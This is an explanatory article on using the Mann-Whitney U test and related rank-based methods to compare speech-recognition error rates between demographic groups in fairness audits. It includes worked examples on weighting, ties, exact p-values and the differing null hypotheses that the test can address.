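# Mann-Whitney and other rank-based tests for comparing error rates across demographic groups

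## What does an audit compare when it compares error rates between groups?

The Mann-Whitney U test compares a measurement between two independent groups of people. It is rank-based, meaning that it uses only the order of the measurements and ignores their size. Auditors of AI systems use it to judge whether a system makes more errors for one demographic group than for another, or whether the gap could easily come from chance differences in who took part. Many of the best-known gaps are in speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found average error rates of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers, a result that Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. An "average error rate" can be defined in several ways, and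 the choice can determine which group has the higher rate.

### Scoring a transcript

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. Speech researchers mostly use the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. A scoring program counts these errors by aligning the transcript with the correct text using the fewest possible edits (*Beyond Word Error Rate*, 2026).

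Suppose someone says "please move my appointment to Friday morning" and the system writes "please move appointment to a Friday mourning". The word "my" is missing (a deletion), "a" is extra (an insertion) and "mourning" replaces "morning" (a substitution). Three errors divided by seven spoken words gives a WER of 43%.

Inserted words count as errors but not as words spoken, so WER can exceed 100%. If a person says "yes" and the system writes "yes it is", the WER is 200%. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, Muller and Roberts (2026) tested a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on single English words spoken by people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech slurred or slow. It produced so many extra words that its WER was 119%. Some studies calculate a character error rate in the same way, counting characters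 instead of words, which suits languages written without spaces.

### Three summaries of a group

To compare groups, an auditor has to summarize each group's error rate as one number. If person *i* out of *n* spoke Nᵢ words and the system made eᵢ errors on them, the auditor can divide the group's total errors by its total words, Σeᵢ / ΣNᵢ, or take the mean of the per-person error rates, (1/n) Σ(eᵢ / Nᵢ). The auditor can also use the median, which is the error rate of the middle person when the group is sorted by error rate.

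| | Group A: errors / words | Group A: rate | Group B: errors / words | Group B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 / 1,000 | 4% | 70 / 1,000 | 7% |
| Person 2 | 50 / 1,000 | 5% | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Person 3 | 50 / 1,000 | 5% | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Person 4 | 60 / 1,000 | 6% | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Person 5 | 150 / 375 | 40% | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |
| Total errors over total words | 350 / 4,375 | 8% | 400 / 5,000 | 8% |
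| Mean of the five rates | | 12% | | 8% |
| Median person | | 5% | | 8% |

Measured by total errors over total words, the two groups have the same error rate. Group A does four percentage points worse by the mean of individual error rates, but three points better by the median. The measures disagree because of person 5 in group A, who has a high error rate and said little. That person supplies under a tenth of the group's words but has a fifth of the weight in the mean. Group A's median would stay at 5% even if the system had got all of that person's words wrong.

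Muller and Roberts had the same weighting problem when comparing two versions of a system rather than two demographic groups. They adapted a speech recogniser to Mandarin speakers with dysarthria by adjusting either all of the layers that process the audio or only the upper third. When the errors of the six test speakers were pooled, the upper-third version's character error rate was 1.31 points lower, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data) ran from 0.25 to 2.16, which excludes zero. When each speaker counted equally, the advantage fell to 0.98 points and the interval included zero. The upper-third version did better for five speakers but 1.12 points worse for the sixth, who had contributed little text and so had less weight in the pooled result.

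Weighting by speaker instead of by recording doesn't always change the results much. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports results both ways for severely affected speakers, and the two differ by less than about 1.6 points across eight systems.

Still, for a claim about how people fare, giving each person one equally weighted error rate seems the right default. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) call this imperative in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Otherwise, the people who talk most dominate the group's figure, and several recordings of one speaker are treated as independent evidence, a problem covered in a later section. Their formula averages the WERs of a person's recordings, which gives a two-word recording as much weight as a fifty-word one. Dividing a person's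 total errors by their total words avoids this, and "per-person error rate" means that figure from here on.

### Why a few people have very high rates

People like Person 5 are common. A per-person error rate cannot fall below zero, and with a good system most people's rates are fairly close to zero. Their rates can rise much further than they can fall, so the distribution is skewed. Most people have low rates, and a long tail of high rates pulls the mean above the median.

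Katkov and Liotta (2026), in *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, calculated WER separately for each speaker ID in three English collections, again using the small version of Whisper. A 90th percentile of 15% means that nine tenths of the IDs had a WER of 15% or lower.

| Collection | Speaker IDs | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (volunteers, own devices) | 9,139 | 7.89% | 6.42% | 15.28% | 31.58% |
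| LibriSpeech (audiobook readers) | 1,949 | 5.01% | 4.45% | 8.43% | 13.85% |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 260 | 11.37% | 10.82% | 15.23% | 22.75% |

In Common Voice, the 99th percentile error rate is almost five times the median. In VoxPopuli, where rates are higher overall, it is about twice the median, so the degree of skew depends a good deal on the speakers and the recording equipment. These figures are calculated by speaker ID, and a Common Voice ID may not correspond to exactly one person, which could make the tail look longer or shorter than it is.

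The skew can be much stronger, and a long tail sometimes comes from a second group that nobody separated out. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) tests a system that reads lips from video. Across 106 speakers, the mean character error rate was 14.65%, twice the median of 7.3%, and individual rates ranged from 1.0% to 52.2%. Gender explained almost none of this variation (14.54% for women, 14.75% for men). Most of the upper tail consisted of the 26 people labeled professional speakers in the dataset, whose error rate was about 31%, compared with 6% for everyone else.

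A gap between groups can also come from a few individuals. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, transcribed five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young British men. Nine had a word error rate between 6% and 8.5%, and the full range was 3.06% to 32.39%. The man with the highest rate spoke quickly, articulated loosely, and broke off or repeated many words. The researchers suspect that this combination caused his errors, since no single feature predicted errors across the group. The speech recognition system did better for the nine men of Punjabi background than for the four of Anglo background, but the three men with the highest error rates were all among those four. Wormald and Harrington attribute the high error rate of one of these three to a regional accent, and those of the other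 two largely to personal habits of speech.

### From a gap to a significance test

With samples that small, different volunteers could have produced a different gap. In 2022, for example, Scott and colleagues tested four commercial systems on sixteen people from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. Averaged over the systems, WER was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. One person whose rate is 20 points above the others' raises a four-person mean by five points, the size of the whole gap. The researchers reported a highly significant difference, using a test that accounted for each speaker being measured on all four systems.

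A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the populations the people came from do not differ in the relevant way. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true.

The p-value for Muller and Roberts's six speakers can be found by counting. If the choice between the two adapted versions did not matter for any speaker, each speaker's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. Six speakers give 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs. Ten of these produce an average gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction, so the p-value is 10/64, or 0.156.

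An auditor declares a result significant when the p-value is at or below a significance threshold fixed in advance, often 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, a sound test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive about one time in twenty. A p-value of 0.156 is therefore not significant, but it doesn't show that the two versions are equally good, because six people may be too few to reveal a difference.

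Power is the probability that a test declares a real gap of a given size significant. It increases with the number of people and the size of the gap, and decreases as people within a group differ more from one another. For comparing two means, Herron and colleagues give the formula n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ², where n is the number of people per group, δ is the gap, σ is the standard deviation of rates between people, and the z values are constants set by the significance threshold and the desired power. For a 10-point gap, a standard deviation of 15 points and 80% power, they calculate that a test for gaps in either direction needs about 35 people per group. The one-directional test they describe would need about 28. Halving the gap to 5 points quadruples the two-directional requirement, to about 141. Recording each person for longer helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the differences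 between people.

All of this assumes independence, meaning that one person's error rate carries no information about another's beyond their belonging to the same group.

### The t-test and skewed data

The usual test for a gap between two means is the t-test. The Welch version, which allows the groups to have unequal variances, divides the gap by an estimate of how much it would vary from one sample to the next:

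t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s² is the variance of the per-person rates in a group, and n is the number of people in that group. The further t is from zero, the smaller the p-value.

For the invented groups above, the gap is 12 − 8 = 4 points. Group A has a variance of 245.5 and group B a variance of 0.5, so the denominator is √(49.1 + 0.1), or about 7. That makes t about 0.57 and the p-value about 0.60. With groups this small, t would have to reach about 2.8 for significance at 0.05. Person 5's extreme rate creates the gap but also inflates the denominator. Raising that rate from 40% to 80% increases t only to 0.80, and no rate would push it past 1.

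Skewed data do not always rule out the t-test, although many auditors conclude that they do because the test assumes a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve). The assumption applies to the sampling distribution of the mean. If an auditor drew many samples and calculated the mean of each, those means should roughly follow a normal curve. By the central limit theorem, they tend to do so as the sample size grows, even when the individual rates do not.

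Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found only two that placed the normality assumption on the mean. He then simulated t-tests on markedly asymmetric data with no real difference in means. At a threshold of 0.05, the false-positive rate was 8.4% with 5 observations, 5.6% with 50 and 5.2% with 500. Under the most extreme asymmetry he tried, it was about 10% with 50 observations and returned to the expected level by 500. The test in his title is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired data, so his case against it does not carry over directly to the Mann-Whitney test. Simulations in *Testing for normality in regression models* gave similar results. Skewed data sets failed a normality check between 20% and 99% of the time, while false-positive rates stayed between 4% and 6%.

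The sample size needed depends on how skewed the data are. Charette and Boudreault, who work with online shopping data at Shopify, report cases in *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) where a million observations were too few. Per-person WER is much less skewed than shoppers' spending, so a few dozen people per group is often enough. Skew matters even less when the two groups are equally large and similarly skewed, because it then mostly cancels out in the difference between the means. It doesn't cancel this way in an audit that compares eight people from a minority with two hundred from the majority.

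Even where its false positives are under control, the t-test can have little power on skewed data because of extreme values like person 5's. Some researchers drop these values. Herron and colleagues removed speakers whose rates lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, reasoning that an average WER above 100% probably reflects some peculiarity of the speaker. That is risky in a fairness audit, because the people a system fails most badly may be the reason for the audit. Dropping person 5 lowers group A's mean from 12% to 5% and makes A look better served than the other group.

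The other common response is to switch to ranks. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) recommend this in a short passage on statistical practice in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies. For the skewed error rates common in speech, they describe the Mann-Whitney U test as a robust alternative for unpaired groups and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test as its paired counterpart. They also advise researchers to report the size of a gap alongside its statistical significance, correct for the number of subgroups compared, and account for the dependence between recordings of one speaker.

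The Mann-Whitney test and the t-test answer different questions, so it is misleading to call the Mann-Whitney test an alternative, as if it were a safer way to answer the same one. In the invented example, four of the five people in group A have lower error rates than anybody in group B. A rank-based test therefore points to group B as the worse served, although group A has the higher mean error rate.

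## How does the Mann-Whitney U test work?

Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945 as a quick way to compare two samples of equal size (Berry, Mielke and Johnston, 2012, *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*). Mann and Whitney (1947) extended it to samples of unequal size in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*. Software now lists it under either name, often as the "Wilcoxon rank-sum test".

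Suppose an auditor measures the word error rate for eight people in each of two groups. The rates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 70 percent in group A and 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 percent in group B. The auditor pools all sixteen people and ranks them by error rate from 1 (lowest) to 16 (highest).

| Error rates | 1% to 7% | 8% to 15% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | B | A |
| Ranks | 1 to 7 | 8 to 15 | 16 |

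The ranks in group A add up to 44 and those in group B to 92. A group of n people always has a rank sum of at least n(n + 1)/2, which it reaches when its members hold the n lowest ranks. For eight people the minimum is 36. Subtracting it gives the statistic U:

U for group A = 44 − 36 = 8

U for group B = 92 − 36 = 56

A group's U is the number of pairs, one person from each group, in which that group's member has the higher rate. This is because a person's rank is one more than the number of people with lower rates, and the subtraction removes the part of the rank sum that comes from people in the same group. There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs here. The person at 70% has a higher rate than all eight people in group B, so group A's U is 8. The other seven people in A have lower rates than everyone in B, so group B's U is 56.

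Since only the order matters, the person at 70% could have had a rate of 16% or 170% without changing either value of U.

Publications don't always report the same statistic for this test. SciPy, a scientific library for Python, reports U for the group entered first, while many textbooks use the smaller U. The R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the test's manual page in the statistics language R, notes that authors disagree on whether to subtract the minimum possible rank sum. An auditor could therefore see 8, 44, 56 or 92 for the same sixteen people.

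### The exact p-value

To get a p-value, the test assumes that group membership has nothing to do with error rates (the next section examines this null hypothesis). The sixteen rates would then have been the same whoever was labeled A, and all 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways of giving that label to eight of the sixteen people would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these labelings for which U is at least as far from its middle value, 32, as it is with the real labels.

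You can count the relabellings that give a particular U without listing all 12,870. U for group A is the sum of eight counts, one for each member of A, of how many people in B that member outranks. U is 2 if one member of A outranks two people in B or if two members outrank one each, so two relabellings give that total. In general, the number of relabellings that give a particular U is the number of ways to write U as a sum of at most eight positive whole numbers, none above eight, ignoring their order. According to Berry and colleagues, Wilcoxon apparently took this shortcut from a 1916 book on combinatorics.

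| U for group A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabellings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 22 | 67 |

So 67 relabellings give a U of 8 or less. By symmetry, another 67 give a U of 56 or more, which is equally extreme in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is 134/12,870, or about 0.010, so the result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

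Mann and Whitney found a rule for calculating the counts for large groups from those for smaller ones. It depends on which group the person with the highest error rate belongs to. If that person is in A, they outrank everyone in B, and the other seven members of A must supply the rest of U. If the person is in B, they add nothing to U and can be ignored. For a U of 8, there is 1 arrangement in the first case (the one in the example) and 21 in the second, which gives the 22 in the table. SciPy's exact calculation still follows this rule.

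Ranks made this test practical before computers. With no ties, the ranks of sixteen people are always 1 to 16, so one table of probabilities works for every comparison of two groups of eight. Relabelling the raw error rates would have required a new calculation for every data set. The blog post *Assumptions and testing* points out that this advantage has disappeared, because a computer can now relabel the raw data and compare the groups by whatever summary the analyst prefers. An auditor who chooses ranks today therefore needs a better reason than convenience, namely that the audit should compare the order of people's error rates.

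### The normal approximation

For larger groups, software usually replaces the exact count with a normal curve. Under the null hypothesis, U has a mean of n₁n₂/2 and a standard deviation of √(n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. In the example these are 32 and √(64 × 17/12) = 9.52. Group A's U is 24 below the mean, so

z = (8 − 32)/9.52 ≈ −2.5

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.012, close to the exact 0.010. Mann and Whitney already described the distribution as almost normal at eight against eight.

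Many programs also apply a continuity correction. Because U changes in whole steps and the normal curve is smooth, they move U half a step closer to the mean before calculating z. In the example, this raises the p-value to 0.014, slightly further from the exact answer. The correction helps a great deal in SciPy's demonstration, which compares the ages at which five men and four women were diagnosed with diabetes. The exact p-value and the corrected approximation are both 0.111, while the uncorrected approximation is 0.086. However, there is no reason to use an approximation with groups that small.

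### The probabilistic index

U depends on the group sizes, so a value of 56 is hard to interpret alone. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives 56/64 = 0.875, the share of pairs in which the person from group B has the higher error rate. This estimates the probabilistic index, the chance that a random member of one population has a higher error rate than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to have higher rates, and 0 or 1 means the groups do not overlap.

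The index describes the size of the difference, and the p-value describes the evidence for it. With eighty people in each group and the same index of 0.875, z would be about 8 instead of 2.5, and the p-value would be tiny.

The index calculated from a sample is uncertain. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) derives a formula for its variance that needs no assumption about the shape of the error rates. For the example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.125 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 1.19. The index is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the interval is only a rough guide with so few people. All of the measured uncertainty comes from the member of A at 70%, since the other fifteen people are perfectly separated.

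The index is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure used in machine learning. An ROC curve shows how well a score separates two classes. Here the score is a person's error rate, and we predict that everyone above some cutoff belongs to group B. As the cutoff falls from 100% to zero, the curve plots the share of group B predicted correctly against the share of group A wrongly assigned to B. In the example, the cutoff first passes the person in A at 70%, and the curve moves one eighth of the way to the right. It then passes everyone in B, and the curve rises straight to the top. Finally, it passes the other seven members of A, and the curve runs along the top to the right-hand edge. The area underneath is a rectangle 7/8 wide and 1 high, which is 0.875.

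*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits Hanley and McNeil with establishing this link in 1982. The same number is used in fields far from speech. For example, Du, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *ULV*, use it to measure how well a gene's activity separates a patient's cells from a healthy person's. In an audit, the AUC in this section measures how well people's error rates reveal which group they are in, and an auditor would like it to be near 0.5. It is easy to confuse with the AUC of the AI system being audited, which measures how well the system does its job.

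Some studies report a rank-biserial correlation instead. It is the share of pairs in which one group's value is higher minus the share in which the other group's value is higher, so in the example it is 56/64 − 8/64 = 0.75. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means neither group tends to have higher values, and it equals twice the index minus 1.

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, unlike either of these figures, is in percentage points of WER. It is the median difference in error rate across all pairs made of one member from each group. The 64 differences in the example (B minus A) have a median of 7, so the estimate is that group B's error rates are 7 points higher. Lowering every rate in B by 7 points would bring the probabilistic index to 0.49, as close to 0.5 as these data allow. The confidence interval contains every shift that the test would not reject at the 0.05 level, and here it runs from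 3 to 10 points.

The R Project warns that this estimate is not the difference between the two medians, which is a common misreading. In the example, the estimate and the difference between medians are both 7. But if three people in one group had rates of 1%, 2% and 9% and three in another had 3%, 10% and 11%, the medians would differ by 8 points and the Hodges-Lehmann estimate would be 2. The estimate is also easiest to interpret when one group's distribution is a shifted copy of the other's, which is clearly not the case here because one rate is 70%.

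### Tied error rates

Each person's error rate is a ratio of small whole numbers, so two people often have the same rate. If everyone reads the same ten words, the only possible word error rates are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and with a good system many people may have 0%.

The standard way to handle ties is to give tied people the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, called the midrank. Suppose the person in group B at 8% had been at 7% instead, tied with someone in A. They would share ranks 7 and 8, so each would get 7.5. Group A's rank sum would rise to 44.5 and its U to 8.5, because the tied pair counts half for each group. The probabilistic index would be 55.5/64, or 0.867.

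Ties also make U vary less from one relabelling to the next, so the normal approximation needs a smaller variance. McGee (2018), in *Case for omitting tied observations in the two-sample t-test*, gives the usual correction, which is equivalent to

variance of U = (n₁n₂/12) × [(N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))]

where N is the total number of people and t is the number who share a given rate. One tied pair among sixteen people barely matters, reducing the standard deviation from 9.522 to 9.515. Because of the cube, a single large block of ties matters far more than several small ones.

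Sills (2024), in *On Integer partitions and the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic*, shows that the counting method for untied data also gives exact p-values for tied data when midranks replace the whole-number ranks. No single table covers all tied data, because each pattern of ties has its own distribution. With the tie at 7%, 148 of the 12,870 relabellings are at least as extreme as the actual labelling, so the p-value rises from 0.0104 to 0.0115.

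Software packages differ in how much of this they do. Around 2000, Bergmann and colleagues ran the same data through eleven packages and got conflicting answers. The data came from an experiment on how long rats could balance on a rotating cylinder, and 19 of the 24 rats tied because the researchers stopped the clock at five minutes. *Assumptions and testing* reports a p-value of about 0.085 if the variance ignores the ties and about 0.015 if it allows for them. The correction roughly halves the variance in this case, which alone determines whether the result is significant at 0.05.

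Statistical programs still differ in how they handle tied data. SciPy uses the normal approximation by default, however small the groups. If a user asks for the exact method, SciPy calculates it as though there were no ties and gives no warning. According to its maker, GraphPad, the commercial program Prism has calculated exact p-values for tied data since version 6, while earlier versions used several approximations. R long used the normal approximation for tied data and printed a warning, but the R Project (2025) announced an exact calculation, which was added in *r-hub/R v4.6.0*. R now uses it by default when each group has fewer than 50 people. An automated log of the change, CRAN's *Package Check Results for Maintainer ‘Peter Dalgaard’* (2025), shows the p-value of a textbook exercise moving from 0.035 to 0.026 on the same data.

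An auditor should therefore state the software, its version, the method and any rounding, and should use an exact calculation for small groups with ties. When a computer averages or subtracts rates, two equal values can end up differing in the sixteenth decimal place, which breaks a tie that should count. The R Project suggests rounding before ranking to prevent this.

In simulations with 3 to 20 people per group and up to half of the values tied, McGee found that midranks distorted the false-positive rate, and recommended dropping the tied observations. That would be a poor choice in most audits, because the tied people are often those whom the system transcribed perfectly, and leaving them out changes the population that the audit describes. An exact calculation on the midranks compares the data only with relabellings that have the same ties, so it avoids the distortion without discarding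 anyone.

### Yes/no outcomes

Some audits have only one yes/no result for each person, such as whether a face-matching system recognised them. Each person's error rate is then either 0% or 100%, so the ranking consists of two large blocks of ties.

Let a and b be the shares of groups A and B for whom the system was wrong. A random member of B does worse than a random member of A with probability b(1 − a), and the two tie with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Adding half of the second figure to the first gives

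probabilistic index = 1/2 + (b − a)/2

The index depends only on the difference between the two groups' error rates. If the system fails 10 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, the index is 0.55.

The significance test simplifies in the same way. StatsDirect's *Mann-Whitney U Test* notes that with ties the test is equivalent to a chi-square test for trend. With only two possible outcomes, that is the ordinary chi-square comparison of two proportions. For the 10 and 20 failures, the z-test for two proportions gives z = 1.980 and the tie-corrected Mann-Whitney test gives 1.975. The values differ because one formula divides by N and the other by N − 1. Both p-values are about 0.048.

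Counting the relabellings exactly gives a p-value of 0.073. Fisher's exact test, the standard exact method for two proportions, gives the same value because the two calculations are identical for yes/no data. So the verdict here can depend on whether the p-value is exact or approximate, but not on whether the test uses ranks or proportions. An auditor with one yes/no result per person may as well compare the proportions directly and report the gap in percentage points. Ranking is useful only when each person has enough cases for their error rate to take many different values.

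## What does a significant Mann-Whitney result say about two groups?

In the example with eight people per group, the Mann-Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.010, and the person from group B had the higher error rate in 56 of the 64 pairs. Yet group A has the higher mean error rate, 12.25% against 11.5%, because one of its members has a rate of 70%. A Welch t-test on the same data gives t ≈ 0.09 and p ≈ 0.93. An auditor who relies on ranks will report that the system serves group B worse, while one who relies on means will report no detectable gap and, if anything, a slightly higher rate for group A. Both calculations are correct, but the tests have different null hypotheses.

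### Four null hypotheses for one p-value

Different textbooks, software manuals and research papers describe the Mann-Whitney test as a test of identical distributions, equal medians, equal means or a probabilistic index of one half. Fay and Proschan (2010) argue in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?* that the same calculation can test many such hypotheses. They call each set of hypotheses and assumptions a "perspective", and the same p-value means something different under each.

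Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides on their paper, judges the perspectives by two properties. A test is valid if its false-positive rate never exceeds the significance threshold when the null hypothesis is true. It is consistent if its power approaches 100% as the groups grow, for every difference that the alternative hypothesis covers. If a test is valid but not consistent, an auditor can trust a significant result, but the test can miss some real differences however large the groups are.

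| Null hypothesis | Extra assumption that makes the p-value valid | Will a large enough sample reveal every departure? | Eight-against-eight sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical distributions | None | No, only those that move the index away from 0.5 | Very different shapes |
| Probabilistic index of 0.5 | Distributions are identical whenever the index is 0.5 | Yes | 0.875, B higher |
| Equal medians | Distributions are identical whenever the medians are equal | Not in general | 4.5% and 11.5%, B higher |
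| Equal means | Distributions are identical whenever the means are equal | Not in general | 12.25% and 11.5%, A higher |

All four rows also require that people be independent of one another. The assumptions in the last three come from how the test computes its p-value. Relabelling people at random is justified only if both groups come from the same distribution, a condition known as exchangeability. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, argues that this condition rarely holds in psychology, where populations with the same average often differ in spread. There is little reason to expect it to hold more often in speech recognition, where a system can have the same median error rate for two groups but far more variable error rates for the group with more accents.

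The hypothesis of identical distributions needs no such assumption, but we learn little from rejecting it and even less from failing to reject it. In Healy's slides, 10,887 boys and 10,557 girls from an American survey of ninth-graders have mean mathematics scores of 40.17 and 40.20, with variances of 152 and 135. If the scores are roughly normal, the difference in variance is about six times its standard error, so the two distributions almost certainly differ. Yet neither the t-tests nor the Mann-Whitney test gives a significant result.

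The Mann-Whitney test misses this difference because it depends on the data only through U, and U divided by the number of pairs converges to the population's probabilistic index as the sample grows. If that index is 0.5, adding people won't make the test reliably detect the difference. Grendár credits David van Dantzig with proving in 1951 that the test is consistent whenever the index differs from 0.5 and, at small enough significance thresholds, only then.

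From this Grendár concludes that textbooks state the wrong null hypothesis, and that the test's real null is an index of 0.5. To support this, he simulated two normal distributions with the same centre, one thirty times as wide as the other, and drew 1,000 values from each. Over 10,000 repetitions the estimated index averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.0155. This is good evidence about what the test can detect, but it doesn't make the usual p-value valid for the broader null hypothesis. The standard formula assumes identical distributions and therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.0129. The true figure is a fifth larger, so about 10% of these samples would be significant at 0.05, although the true index is exactly 0.5. Grendár recognises the mismatch and so derives a corrected variance.

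Rejecting identical distributions also doesn't establish which group fares worse. Schlag (2015), in *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing?*, surveyed 32 economics papers and reports that all of them misused rank tests by claiming that one method was better than another without making the necessary assumptions.

Stochastic ordering is the fairly mild assumption that, whatever cutoff an auditor picks, the share of people with error rates above it is at least as large in group B as in group A. According to Healy, if the groups are either identical or ordered in this way, the Mann-Whitney test is valid and consistent, and so is the t-test in large samples. The mean, the median and the index then cannot rank the groups in opposite orders.

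Auditors can look for violations by plotting the share of each group above every cutoff. In the example, the two curves cross. All eight members of B and one member of A are above 7.5%, but only the member of A is above 20%. Curves often cross by chance in samples this small, but a clear crossing in a large sample means that the choice of summary statistic can change which group looks worse.

### Why it is not a test of medians

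Karch notes that psychologists often present the Mann-Whitney test as a comparison of medians. This is correct if the two groups' distributions differ only by a shift. Such a shift moves the mean and every percentile by the same amount as the median, so the test then compares means as much as medians.

Error rates rarely differ by a pure shift. If a system transcribes some people in group A perfectly, a five-point shift would mean that nobody in group B has an error rate below 5%. It is more plausible that the system makes twice as many errors for everyone in B, which stretches the distribution. A significant Mann-Whitney result still indicates a difference in medians under a pure stretch, because taking logarithms turns the stretch into a shift without changing the order of people. With more complicated differences, a significant result no longer implies that the medians differ.

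Two groups can have the same median but very different outcomes. In one of Karch's examples, 40% of untreated patients do not improve and 60% improve slightly. Among treated patients, 60% improve slightly and 40% lose all their symptoms. The median patient improves slightly in both groups, but a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated one 64% of the time and never does worse.

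The median and the rank test can even disagree about which group is worse off. Suppose a system handles some accents well and others badly, and an audit covers 25 people from each group:

| | People with low rates | People with high rates | Median | Mean (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12 people, 1% to 3% | 13 people, 19% to 21% | about 19% | 11% |
| Group B | 13 people, 4% to 6% | 12 people, 24% to 26% | about 6% | 15% |

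With 25 people in each group, the median is the thirteenth person's rate. That rate is high in group A and low in group B, so A's median is roughly three times B's. But A's twelve low-rate people all have lower rates than everyone in B, and A's other thirteen have lower rates than B's top twelve. B therefore has the higher rate in 12 × 25 + 13 × 12 = 456 of the 625 pairs, or 73%. If no two rates are tied, the p-value is about 0.005, with B worse served. The mean is also higher in B. The median disagrees because one person crossing from one cluster to the other can move it by 13 points or more.

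Treating a significant Mann-Whitney result as evidence of different medians becomes more misleading as samples grow. Karch simulated two distributions with a median of 0.5, one spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other with half its values spread between 0 and 0.5 and half between 0.5 and 1.5. The upper half of the second distribution reaches further, so the probabilistic index is 0.56. As the groups grew towards 1,000 people each, the share of significant Mann-Whitney results rose towards 100%. If the test were used to compare medians, all of those results would be false positives.

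### Unequal spread

When data are skewed, a difference in spread can produce a significant result even if the means are equal. Widening a right-skewed distribution of error rates while holding its mean fixed lowers most people's rates slightly and raises a few people's rates a lot. In most pairs, the person from the wider group then has the lower error rate, as in the eight-against-eight example.

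Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, measured how often this happens by drawing samples from skewed (gamma and lognormal) distributions. The two groups in each comparison had the same mean and skewness, but their standard deviations differed by between 5% and 50%. He used seven group sizes, from 10 to 1,000 people, and repeated each case 10,000 times. The table gives the percentage of results significant at 0.05, averaged over 32 combinations of skewness and spread.

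| People per group | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney, gamma data | 9.5 | 18.0 | 28.9 | 41.6 | 56.9 | 74.7 |
| Mann-Whitney, lognormal data | 5.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 26.5 | 54.3 |
| Welch t-test, gamma data | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The Welch test gave almost the same results for lognormal data as for gamma data. But in one case with strong skew, a 10% difference in standard deviation and 1,000 people per group, the Mann-Whitney test gave a significant result 99% of the time for gamma data and 28% of the time for lognormal data. Fagerland notes that the two gamma curves look almost identical.

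He describes the medians as equal too. They cannot have been exactly equal, because when two skewed distributions have the same shape, the wider one has a larger gap between its mean and its median. With other shapes, the means and medians can both be equal. If everyone in group A has an error rate of 10%, and group B has 20% of its people at 6%, 40% at 10% and 40% at 12%, both groups have a mean and a median of 10%. The probabilistic index is still 0.6, so a large sample would give a significant result.

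The true probabilistic index in the 99% case was 0.56, and the test detected it, so Fagerland doesn't treat the result as an arithmetic fault. His objection is that most researchers who run the test want to compare means or medians, and he recommends t-tests "almost exclusively" for large studies of means. He also found that with 250 people per group, the Mann-Whitney test gave a smaller p-value than the t-test in 70% to 83% of runs, depending on the type of data. An auditor who tries both tests and keeps the smaller p-value will therefore find false gaps too often, which is a good reason to name the test before seeing the data.

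Unequal spread causes a separate problem when the index really is 0.5. The p-value itself is then wrong, and the size of the error depends on which group is larger. Karch simulated two normal distributions with the same centre, one with four times the variance of the other, and made one group twice the size of the other. The Mann-Whitney test's false-positive rate stayed near 9% even in the largest samples. Grendár's variance formula shows how this depends on group size. For Karch's two distributions and large samples, it implies these false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.05:

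| Ratio of group sizes | Smaller group is more variable | Larger group is more variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 1 to 2 | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 13% | 0.6% |

(Karch's text places the greater variance in the larger group, but his 9% fits the opposite arrangement, so he probably swapped the two in the description.)

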